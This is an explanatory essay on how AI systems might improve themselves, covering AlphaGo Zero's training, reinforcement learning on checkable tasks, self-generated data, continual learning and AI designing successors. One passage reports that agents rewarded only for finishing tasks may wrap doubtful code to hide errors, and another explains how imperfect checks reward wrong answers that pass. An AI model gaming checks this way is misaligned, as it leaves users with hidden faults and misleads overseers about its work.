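1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. In each one, it follows moves that led to good positions in earlier simulations, or that the network rates highly but the program has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network forecasts the winner from there, and the program averages this forecast into its value for every move along the way.
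2. The program turns the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities and picks its move from those. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
3. Training software adjusts the network's weights so that its move probabilities get closer to those from the search, and its forecast gets closer to the actual result. The updated network guides the search in the next round of games.

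The software makes these adjustments by reducing a number called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the result of the game, +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost, and *v* is the network's forecast of *z*. The list *p* holds the network's probability for each move, and *π* holds the probabilities from the search. π · log p is the sum over all moves of the search probability times the logarithm of the network's probability. *θ* stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and *c* is a small constant. The last term, c‖θ‖², penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

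Suppose the network gives two moves a probability of 50 per cent each and forecasts a result of 0.2. The search then assigns 90 per cent to the first move and 10 per cent to the second, and the player wins. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and it would fall to 0.01 if the forecast rose to 0.9. The second term is 0.69, and it would fall to 0.33, its lowest possible value, if the network's probabilities matched those from the search.

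The network can learn from its own games because the search plays much better than the network does alone. In the final version, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it chose its most probable move, and 5,185 with search. Training therefore always gives the network a better player to copy. The game's result also corrects forecasts that are consistently wrong, because it comes from the rules and not from the network.

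### The results of 2017

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero outperformed the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that program 100 games to 0.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It played better at first and remained better at predicting them, but the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed its play within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later came to favour previously unknown variations. It learned ladders, a way of capturing stones that people learn as beginners, only late in its training.

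A larger version trained for 40 days and won the 89–11 match against AlphaGo Master, the program that had beaten Ke Jie. Master used the same algorithm and network design but also learned from human games and hand-made features. Starting from human play may have made Master weaker, but it still exceeded the human level because it too went on to learn by self-play. It had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

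The same method then worked in other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which uses the same loss but sets *z* to 0 for draws. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading program, after four hours of training, and then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest. In shogi, it beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws. Training was fast partly because 5,000 chips were generating games. Four hours on that many chips is equivalent to more than two years on one.

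### The same idea in language models

For language models, an automatic check replaces the game's result. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with training on human preferences, in which a second model learns to predict which answers people like. The automatic check doesn't need a second model, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests.

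In a common version, the model writes eight solutions to a problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software then makes the words of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable.

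This gives the model less information than AlphaGo Zero gets. AlphaGo Zero's search produces a better set of probabilities for every move, whereas here every word in a successful solution gets the same credit, including any mistakes that didn't affect the outcome.

The model also has far more options to explore. A Go player has at most 362 options per move, including passing, but a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and one solution often takes thousands of tokens. Random attempts would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so developers have to start with a model that has already learned from human text. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), this head start makes success possible, but attempts that depart from familiar reasoning are mostly nonsense, so training discourages them.

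Self-play also supplies an equally strong opponent. One side wins every game of Go, even between two beginners, so there is always something to learn. The difficulty of a mathematics problem, however, doesn't adjust to the model's ability. If all eight solutions are wrong, or all eight are right, they all have the average reward, so they all score zero and the model learns nothing.

Outside mathematics and programming, there may be no fixed rules or perfect simulator either. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows exactly which position follows each move. Ding and Wang (2026) point out in *Grounded Scaling* that search engines shuffle their top results and recommendation systems add random variation, so the same request can bring different answers. In their example, an AI agent has to complete six steps to buy something. If each step works 90 per cent of the time and the agent never retries,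 the purchase succeeds 53 per cent of the time. With one independent retry per step, the figure would be 94 per cent. Ding and Wang recommend training agents on commercial marketplaces with reliable, checkable data. They work for Alibaba, which runs such marketplaces and could benefit from this recommendation.

### Does this training add ability?

A model that improves with practice may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99^256). Training that raised its accuracy to 30 per cent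 would make it far more useful, but would raise its pass@256 only from about 92 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

Yue and colleagues compared base models, which have not yet had reinforcement learning, with trained versions of the same models. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one experiment, a model with about seven billion weights practised on 2,000 mathematics problems:

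| Stage of training | Right on one attempt (%) | Right at least once in 256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 |

Of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, the same base model solved 23 at least once. A version that other researchers had trained solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made the model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve, and slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

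Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. The answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that were easy to guess and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to most of these problems. The pattern also held in programming, where random guesses almost never pass a full set of tests.

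Training on a stronger model's worked solutions did widen the range. This can help a small model catch up, but it can't explain how the most capable system improves further, since it has no stronger model to learn from. In Go, search took the place of a stronger model by finding better moves for the system to learn from.

### Longer training and the argument about steps

The main reply is that the training in these experiments was too short or badly arranged. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a 2025 project called ProRL found that prolonged training let a model solve some problems that the base model had not solved in many attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that these gains came on puzzles with shapes made of letters, where the base model was weak to begin with. It also reports its own experiment, in which training in stages brought a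 model to 100 per cent on a family of artificial problems designed to require new strategies.

Training in stages may help because it gives a model a way to learn when all eight of its answers are wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes that a model has no successful attempts to learn from on problems just beyond its range. It needs outside help, such as a series of easier problems leading up to the hard one.

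*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that becoming more reliable at simple steps can be enough to give a model a new ability. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95 per cent a step, it will solve the long problem 36 per cent of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

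Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in a solution training makes a difference. They ran a base model and its trained version together on 120 competition problems, using the base model's first choice for each token unless the trained model's differed, in which case they used the trained model's. The two differed at about 4 per cent of positions. The base model alone was right 10.0 per cent of the time, the trained model 19.3 per cent and this hybrid 18.4 per cent, so about nine tenths of the gain came from a small fraction of the text. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, produced about a third of the gain.

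The training may be less superficial than these results suggest, because the hybrid's solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, and 4 per cent of that is roughly 250 interventions. A weak chess player who got a master's advice at every critical moment would also play most of the moves alone. Researchers also have to train the second model before they can know where to intervene or what to write.

The same experiments suggest that training does more than make a model's most likely answers more frequent. Zhang and colleagues tried a sampling method that makes those answers more frequent without any training. On an easier set of problems, it raised accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while the trained model reached 84.4 per cent. On the competition problems, it brought no consistent gain.

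With 256 attempts each, the hybrid also solved more of the problems than the trained model, 67.5 per cent against 61.4. Higher accuracy therefore does not have to bring the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found.

The experiments suggest that short training runs on small models mostly make existing abilities reliable. This is less of a limit than it sounds, because success at long tasks depends largely on reliability. It is also hard to define a new ability. Even AlphaGo Zero's first, random version had some tiny chance of playing a perfect game, but nobody would say that it could already play Go. Yue and colleagues recognise that random guessing would eventually succeed given unlimited attempts, so they base their claim on numbers of attempts that are practical to run, up to about a thousand. None of these experiments used models anywhere near as capable as those behind the mathematics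 of autumn 2026.

### Systems that write their own problems

If a system could write problems of the right difficulty for itself, it would have something like the equal opponent in Go. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on Yue's study, tried this with a system called Absolute Zero. One language model writes and solves small programming puzzles. To solve a puzzle, the model must predict what a program will output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer then runs the code to check the answer.

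The model gets a reward for solving a puzzle and another for setting a good one. The reward for setting a puzzle is zero if the model always or never solves it, and otherwise one minus the model's success rate. A puzzle solved in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, and one solved in four earns 0.5. This favours puzzles that are hard but still possible. The system improved at both programming and mathematics and matched or beat similar models that had practised on thousands of human-written problems. The "zero" in its name refers only to the absence of such problems, because the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

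### Yang's thesis and the trade of quantity for quality

A system can also write the text for its first stage of training. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), Zitong Yang's doctoral thesis at Stanford, defines a continually self-improving AI as one that can improve itself better than its human creators can. Yang asks for three abilities: adding new knowledge to its weights without losing old abilities, producing its own training data, and choosing its own learning method. The thesis includes an experiment on each.

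For the second, Yang's team imagined that developers had run out of new text. They trained a model with three billion weights on 10 billion tokens of web text, repeated twenty times. They then found pairs of similar documents in that text and taught the model to write one when given the other. The model wrote 75 billion tokens of new documents this way. For example, it wrote an essay on espresso machines from a page about coffee houses in San Diego. Finally, they trained a fresh model on a mixture of the original and new text, using the same total amount of computation.

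The fresh model averaged 50.0 per cent on six question-answering tests, compared with 47.7 for the model that had only repeated the original text. A third model, trained on twenty times as much human text without repeating any, averaged 53.2. The self-written text therefore produced 42 per cent of the gain that the extra human text did. In larger experiments, the share was between 48 and 58 per cent. No stronger model helped write the text, so the gain must have come from connections between documents that ordinary training had not fully used.

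In the experiment on learning methods, AI models proposed changes to a training program, coded them and tested them over hundreds of attempts. The best method raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, just above the 68.8 per cent that the best student in a Stanford course achieved on the same task. On a second task, the models cut a training run from about 36 minutes to just under 20, while the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

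Yang concludes that quantity made up for quality in all three experiments: "Human data is better, but AI data is infinite." Yang calls this success by brute force and asks whether a created system could surpass its creators in some deeper way. Yang thinks it could, and offers an analogy, while acknowledging that it is suggestive and not a proof. Einstein's equations implied that the universe could not be static, but in 1917 he changed them to avoid this result, and twelve years later Edwin Hubble found evidence that the universe was expanding. This is close to Turing's point that people don't know all the consequences of what they write down.

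AlphaGo Zero is better evidence because its own games were more useful for training than human games. Search improved each move and the rules of Go determined each winner, while nothing comparable improved or tested Yang's generated documents. Whether self-generated data is better than human data seems to depend largely on how it is improved and tested before training.

### Training on unfiltered output

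Without such a step, quality can decline from one generation of models to the next. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare fact, and a model writes a thousand new documents in the same proportions. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case a second model trained only on those documents can't learn it. Each generation loses more rare material in this way and adds its own errors.

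Researchers call this model collapse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before. Given the start of a passage about medieval church building, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that the damage stays limited if developers keep the original human text and add the generated text to it. Yang's team kept the original text and trained on generated text for only one round.

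Checking a model's answers removes the wrong ones but doesn't preserve variety. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 16 solutions from the base model had on average 15.6 different openings, while 16 from the trained model had 3.2. A model that always starts the same way may keep failing on a problem that needs another approach, even if every example in its training was correct.

### When nobody can score the answer

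Even in mathematics, the usual check can miss flawed reasoning because the reward depends only on the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's answer changes when researchers cut its written reasoning short, and whether a second model can reach the same answer from that reasoning. As its title says, rewarding right answers guarantees neither. Checking a complete proof in Lean avoids this problem because every step has to be valid.

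Small errors in a check matter most on problems that a system rarely solves. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, only about 1 per cent of its rewarded answers are wrong. If it is right once in a thousand attempts, about 91 per cent of its rewarded answers are wrong, and training mostly teaches it to produce wrong answers that pass the check. Ding and Wang argue on similar grounds that imperfect checks limit how far a system can improve from its own data.

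No program can decide which legal strategy or theory of history is best, though people can if they understand the answers. When they don't, developers could wait to see an answer's consequences, as Silver and Sutton suggest, but a company's strategy may take ten years to succeed or fail, and the outcome may be due to luck.

Another approach is to help weaker judges. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. But the debaters' advantage over the judges was access to the text, which they could quote. Quotations may not help a judge who can't follow a superhuman argument.

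A strong model might also outperform the weak judge it learns from. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by training GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above the weaker model but below what it could do when trained on correct answers. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to the judgment developers need.

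### How far the gains spread

Developers would not need a judge for every task if practice on checkable problems also improved a model's other work. Some of the benefit clearly spreads within mathematics. The model that Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems went from 34.5 to 74.4 per cent on a separate, easier set after 150 steps. The next 300 steps raised its accuracy by 16.4 points on the practice problems, but by only 3.2 on new problems from the same source and 1.9 on the easier set. By then, it was mostly getting better at problems it had already seen. Two thousand problems is a small number, and a developer with millions of varied ones would probably see the gains spread further.

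The uneven results of late 2026 suggest that gains in one field carry over to others only to a limited extent. GPT-6 Astra did far better on very hard mathematics problems than on a test of professional work, and METR found models much better at coding than at designing evaluations. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the tasks also differ in difficulty and in how much human text there is to learn from.

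A proper test would give the same model tasks that no program had scored in training, both before and after it practiced on checkable problems. Skills such as keeping track of assumptions and noticing contradictions should carry over to a historical essay, but the ability to judge which causes of a war mattered most may not. If practice did make a model better at that judgment than every living historian, the historians marking its essays might well lower its score for disagreeing with them.

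## Whether a system must keep learning after it is released

The reinforcement learning that made models so good at mathematics ends before release, and the weights stay fixed afterward. Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think this is a fundamental mistake. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton finds it weird that anyone claims PhD-level expertise for a system that no longer learns. He also objects to the term "continual learning" because, he says, until recently nobody thought there was any other kind.

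### Three senses of self-directed growth

People who say that a superintelligence must grow on its own may mean that it has to update its own weights, choose what to learn, or set its own aims. A system can do any one of these without the others. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates the weights of its autocomplete model with data from its users, but the model doesn't choose what to learn. An agent with fixed weights can choose which parts of an unfamiliar program to study and keep notes on them. It could also choose its own projects if its operator told it to find something worth doing.

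*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) introduces a test of learning on the job and sorts this ability into five tiers. In the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from and how it stores the result. In the second, the agent makes those decisions itself while it works on tasks that people set. In the third, it does this in unfamiliar fields, and in the fourth, it designs research on a problem that someone else has chosen. The agent chooses its own research problems only in the fifth tier. The paper places current products such as Codex and Claude Cowork in the first tier, with signs of the second. It counts lasting changes to either an agent's notes or its weights as learning.

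Sutton and Javed require the system's weights to keep changing after release. They also want the agent to choose much of what it learns, by building its own model of the world and finding its own concepts. Sutton considers having a goal central to intelligence, but a person can supply the goal. Javed gives the example of someone who wants a drone that navigates by echoes.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, requires a superintelligence to learn on the job and retain what it learns. His argument would work equally well if the system stored that learning outside its weights, and he envisions people assigning the jobs. Rafael Rafailov, a researcher at the startup Thinking Machines Lab, wants a system that proposes its own theories and experiments, but its developers would still reward it for exploring and learning. None of these four researchers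 requires a superintelligence to set its own aims.

### A world too large to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed base their case on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent's mind. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally large systems can't each hold a complete model of the other. Every agent therefore has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in.

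An assistant might have room for 1,000 of the million facts about its employer's business that could matter, while each month's work depends on a different 1,000. If its facts were chosen at random and never changed, it would know on average one of the 1,000 it needed each month. If it could replace them every month, it could know nearly all the facts it needed.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports Javed and Sutton's argument that larger computers would not solve this, because more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. *The World Is Bigger!* describes a formal setting in which an agent of any size is limited because it is part of its own environment. The opposing view is the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that different networks converge on the same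 underlying description of reality as they become more capable. If so, an agent trained once in enough simulated worlds might cope with the real one without learning anything more.

Sutton and Javed doubt that simulations can be good enough. To simulate flying by echoes, engineers would first have to understand how it works. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that their engineers probably had to keep correcting the simulation against real roads. He would rather have the agent build its own model and correct it from experience.

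The big world hypothesis is a good reason to expect a system that keeps adapting to outperform the same system with everything frozen. Even a system that knew the laws of nature perfectly wouldn't know what an employer decided yesterday. But it doesn't follow that a frozen system must be worse than people, because the world is too large for their brains too. Nor does it follow that the weights have to change, because the assistant in the example could look up each month's facts in a file.

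Javed's best example of learning that a file couldn't replace is a physical skill, relearning to walk. People who lose the sense of how their body is positioned can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to do it again by watching their feet. A note reading "watch your feet" would give them the idea on the first day, but they would still need the years of practice.

### The eager student and the superhuman learner

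In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that "a human being is not an AGI", because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge, and that people instead "rely on continual learning". He imagined producing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", who knows little at first and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn every job rather than one that can already do every job, and Sutskever agreed.

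A system that keeps learning after release might do worse than a median adult at many kinds of work on its first day, and far better a year later. How far the first general system exceeds people would then depend on when someone tests it.

Patel added that copies of the system could learn different jobs at the same time and combine what they had learned in one model, which people can't do. That model would in effect be superintelligent even if no AI had improved its own software. Sutskever thought that wide use of such systems would probably bring rapid economic growth, but said it was hard to know how rapid. He also expected that today's methods "will go some distance and then peter out". He has a financial interest in being right, since his company had raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

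Rafailov made a similar forecast in a talk the month before, which VentureBeat reported: "I believe that the first superintelligence will be a superhuman learner." He complained that a coding agent may work hard to understand a program one day but has to start again the next, so that "every day is their first day of the job".

Rafailov blames the way developers reward models. An agent that gets credit only for finishing the current task has no reason to learn anything that would help with the next one. It may even wrap doubtful code in an instruction that hides errors, which finishes the task but leaves the problem for later. He would instead have a model work through a whole textbook, chapter by chapter, and reward its progress rather than the number of exercises it solves.

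Unlike Sutton and Javed, who want new learning algorithms, Rafailov thinks most of the necessary engineering exists and developers lack the right data and objectives. Models learned general reasoning by practising on mathematics and code, so he expects they could learn how to learn in a similar way. If he is right, much of a system's ability to learn after release would come from its earlier training.

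### Why networks forget

If a model updates its weights after every experience, the new training tends to destroy old abilities. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to a number, and then to add two. As it learned to add two, it lost the ability to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because many tasks share the same weights, and training adjusts those weights to fit each new example.

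A network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, can show the problem. It multiplies the first input by *a* and the second by *b*, then adds the results. Suppose it has learned that the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2, with both weights at 1. A new example requires the inputs 1 and 0 to give 3. Changing *b* has no effect because the second input is 0, so training raises *a* to 3. The old inputs then give 4 instead of 2. Setting *a* to 3 and *b* to −1 would satisfy both examples, but training on the new one alone does not change *b*.

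The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight network, alternating between the examples leads to the solution that satisfies both. Replay also works for language models. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued training existing models on new text and matched the results of retraining from scratch on everything. Old text made up 5 per cent of the training text when the new text was in English, like the old, and 25 per cent when it was in German. They also had to adjust the size of the training steps. But replay requires developers to keep the old data, and it protects only the abilities that the replayed examples use.

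A system called SEAL tries to make better use of new material rather than protect old knowledge. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, and a fixed procedure trains the model on that list. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kinds of lists that led to good answers.

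With this method, the model answered 47.0 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5 per cent when it trained on the passage itself. Its own lists worked better than lists by the stronger model GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, a small model chose how to vary the examples of a visual puzzle and which training settings to use. It succeeded in 72.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent before it practised making these choices. But this test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

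SEAL gives the model some choice over how it is trained, but people choose the passages and write the questions that determine its reward. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle modify itself with any program, whereas SEAL lets it choose only training data and settings. SEAL also doesn't solve forgetting, so the model gets worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it learns new ones.

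Sutton nonetheless calls forgetting "totally curable". He would give each weight its own step size, which determines how far the weight moves after an example, and have the network learn the step sizes too. Suppose the small network has a third weight, *c*, which starts at 0 and multiplies an input that was 0 in the old example. In a new example, the inputs 1, 0 and 1 should give 3. With equal step sizes, training raises *a* and *c* by 1 each, so the old example then gives 3 instead of 2. If *a* has a tiny step size and *c* a large one, *c* rises to about 2 and the old answer hardly changes.

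Sutton's other proposal, continual backpropagation, addresses a different problem, which is that a network trained on a long series of tasks can gradually lose its ability to learn new ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy on the current task fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the 2,000th task. Ordinary training sets random weights only at the start, and the weights gradually become less varied. Continual backpropagation repeatedly replaces a few little-used units with new random ones, and in the experiment this preserved the network's ability to learn. The experiment didn't test whether the network could still do the old tasks.

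Sutton and Javed hope to combine the two methods in the next couple of years at their new company, Oak Lab. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new language model from scratch, rather than apply the methods to an existing one, so that it learns how to learn along with everything else. He expects such systems to do worse than current ones at first, and thinks this is why large companies won't try.

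### What fixed weights can already do

Models with fixed weights have already produced mathematical results beyond the best human experts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that had been open since the 1970s. Yet the same model appeared to be very poor at learning simple games, scoring only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games from ARC Prize.

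Sutton's explanation for this contrast is that the rules of mathematics are known, and Lean can work out exactly what follows from each step. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn how things work before it can plan, and he says AI has no real examples of a system that does both.

However, much of the low score came from the interface. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

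The same kind of change raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7 per cent with the standard interface to 99.9 per cent. At the "high" reasoning setting, it also cut the cost of the test to ARC Prize from about $40,700 to $18,800. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra now scored 96.7 per cent.

These gains show that a model can learn a great deal within a game without changing its weights. The standard interface let Astra keep notes, and it wrote good ones in its own compact algebra, recording positions, controls and planned moves. But it did far better when it could keep its full reasoning, so even careful notes must have left out much of what it had worked out.

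Astra also came close to what Sutton said was missing. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote three programs for a maze game, one to find routes, one to model moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. But the games have fixed rules and Astra's memory covers only one game at a time, so the results don't show whether skill would build up from one game to the next.

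Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that larger models will stop improving soon. It quotes Hassabis, who thinks there is a roughly 50 per cent chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing.

### What a written procedure is worth

Stored skills are another substitute for new weights. An agent that has worked out how to do something could write down the procedure and follow it the next time. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides an indirect estimate of how much this might help. It tests AI agents on 60 research projects in 11 sciences, each with four levels of guidance.

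In one project, the agent has to predict how a physical system will change. The task has four levels, all with the same data and scoring rules. At the first level, the agent gets the governing equation and step-by-step instructions for solving it. At the second, it is told only the type of equation to use and which methods suit it. At the third, it gets only the measurements and the goal. The fourth level adds plausible but irrelevant information.

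| Guidance | Average of 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol, highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| Goal, data and distractions | 27.0 | 50.4 |

About nine tenths of the loss occurs when the agents no longer have the written procedure. Telling them which method to use adds only about 2.5 points on average. Zhou and colleagues conclude that today's systems have less trouble choosing a method than turning it into a working procedure.

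Turing Post's *Permanent Dawn* connects this result to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". For example, people mostly learn a surgeon's skill by working next to the surgeon for years. If research depends on this kind of skill, an agent can't preserve that skill in notes.

But people can write down most of the know-how that the agents lacked in ASI-Bench, since experts did so for the first level. An agent that saved a good procedure after its first success might get a similar advantage on the next project of the same type. It would also use fewer tokens, since agents used 4.35 million per task with the full procedure and 6.91 million with only the method.

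This estimate is probably too optimistic. Experts wrote and checked the procedures, whereas an agent might save its own mistakes. The full procedure also specifies parameter choices, which may help an agent match the reference answer even where other choices would be scientifically reasonable. And the projects are independent of each other, so ASI-Bench doesn't measure whether an agent improves with experience.

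### Five assignments in the same job

The *Continual Learning Exam* is designed to measure such improvement. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task consists of five assignments in the same job. In one task, an engineer maintains an old processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes in newer versions, then measures the effect of one bug, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares it for a security review and writes a list of known faults for customers. Later assignments depend on results from earlier ones.

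Each agent worked through all 120 tasks in the same order. Its weights stayed fixed, but it could carry notes and skills from one task to the next. It had to pass each assignment to unlock the next, and passing meant getting every item right on a checklist that averaged about 27 items. In one version of the test, agents had a single attempt at each assignment. In the other, an agent that failed was told which category of requirement it had missed and could try once more.

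The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code software, passed 42.2 per cent of assignments with one attempt and 47.7 per cent with two. With two attempts, it completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. The second attempt raised the score by a median of 5.3 percentage points across the 17 systems tested.

The low scores don't necessarily mean that the agents failed to learn. Suppose an agent neither learned nor forgot anything and had a constant 75 per cent chance of passing each assignment it reached. It would complete all five in 24 per cent of tasks and pass 46 per cent of assignments overall, close to Opus 5's results of 23 and 48 per cent. Later assignments have longer checklists, so a steady pass rate might hide some learning. But agents reach the later assignments mostly in tasks that suit them, which could keep the pass rate steady even without learning.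 The paper acknowledges that isolating the effect of retained knowledge would require comparing these results with a run that wiped the agent's memory before each task.

The scores are also uncertain because an AI system graded the work. In a sample, it agreed with human graders on 96.9 per cent of checklist items. If the disagreements were independent, more than half of all submissions would contain at least one disagreement. Wrongly rejecting a single item fails an assignment, but wrongly accepting one changes the result only if every other item passes, so the scores are more likely to be too low than too high.

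The software around a model affects how well it performs. Given two attempts, the same six models passed an average of 28.2 per cent of assignments with the program Hermes-Agent and 16.8 per cent with OpenClaw. These programs manage an agent's memory, but they also run its tools and control what it reads, so the gap doesn't show how much improving memory would help.

### From hours to months

Opus 5's longer run took 59 hours of working time, while Patel guesses that a new employee at Sutskever's company needs about six months to become productive. None of these tests shows whether notes and stored skills would continue to produce gains over six months.

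A long context window and written notes may not be enough to replace learning after release. If an office worker reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day, a model that can take in a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would run out of room in less than two months and have to summarise. If each summary kept 90 per cent of the important information in the previous one, only about 35 per cent would remain after ten rounds. The model could keep the full records in files, but it would have to search for the right ones. An experienced engineer, by contrast, may sense that a design is wrong without remembering the past failure that they learned this from.

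Developers can also retrain the model on records of its work, as Cursor does. Retraining on a large batch of data from many users damages old abilities less than updating the model after every example. Javed considers pooled retraining inefficient because he wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific, without competing with 100,000 other users over what it should learn.

Frequent retraining may still be enough to keep frozen models ahead of people in general skills. Suppose a new employee starts out half as productive as a model and improves by 10 per cent a month. If the model never changed, the employee would overtake it in the eighth month. If the developer released a version twice as good every six months, the employee would never catch up, even if they kept improving at the same rate indefinitely. But each new version would have no more information about the employer's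 business than the last, unless it inherited good notes or the developer trained it on the company's records.

Pooling experience can make up for slow learning when many copies of a system do similar work. A reporter for Transformer learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, which only a fleet could do. A small company with its own machines, customers and habits produces far too little experience for a system that learns so slowly. If much of the necessary skill is also hard to write down, a long-serving employee could remain better at that company's work than a model that stopped learning at release, even one that surpasses every expert in mathematics.

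## AI systems that design their successors

A model that stops learning at release can still help build a better successor. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and many other forecasts of very rapid progress depend on this recursive self-improvement, though Byrnes's forecast does not. How far the process goes depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### The proportionality thesis

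Chalmers considers the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the best machine people can build is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, that machine can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same. Chalmers suggests, for illustration, that a superintelligence might need 100 times human intelligence. At 10 per cent a generation, the 49th machine would reach that level.

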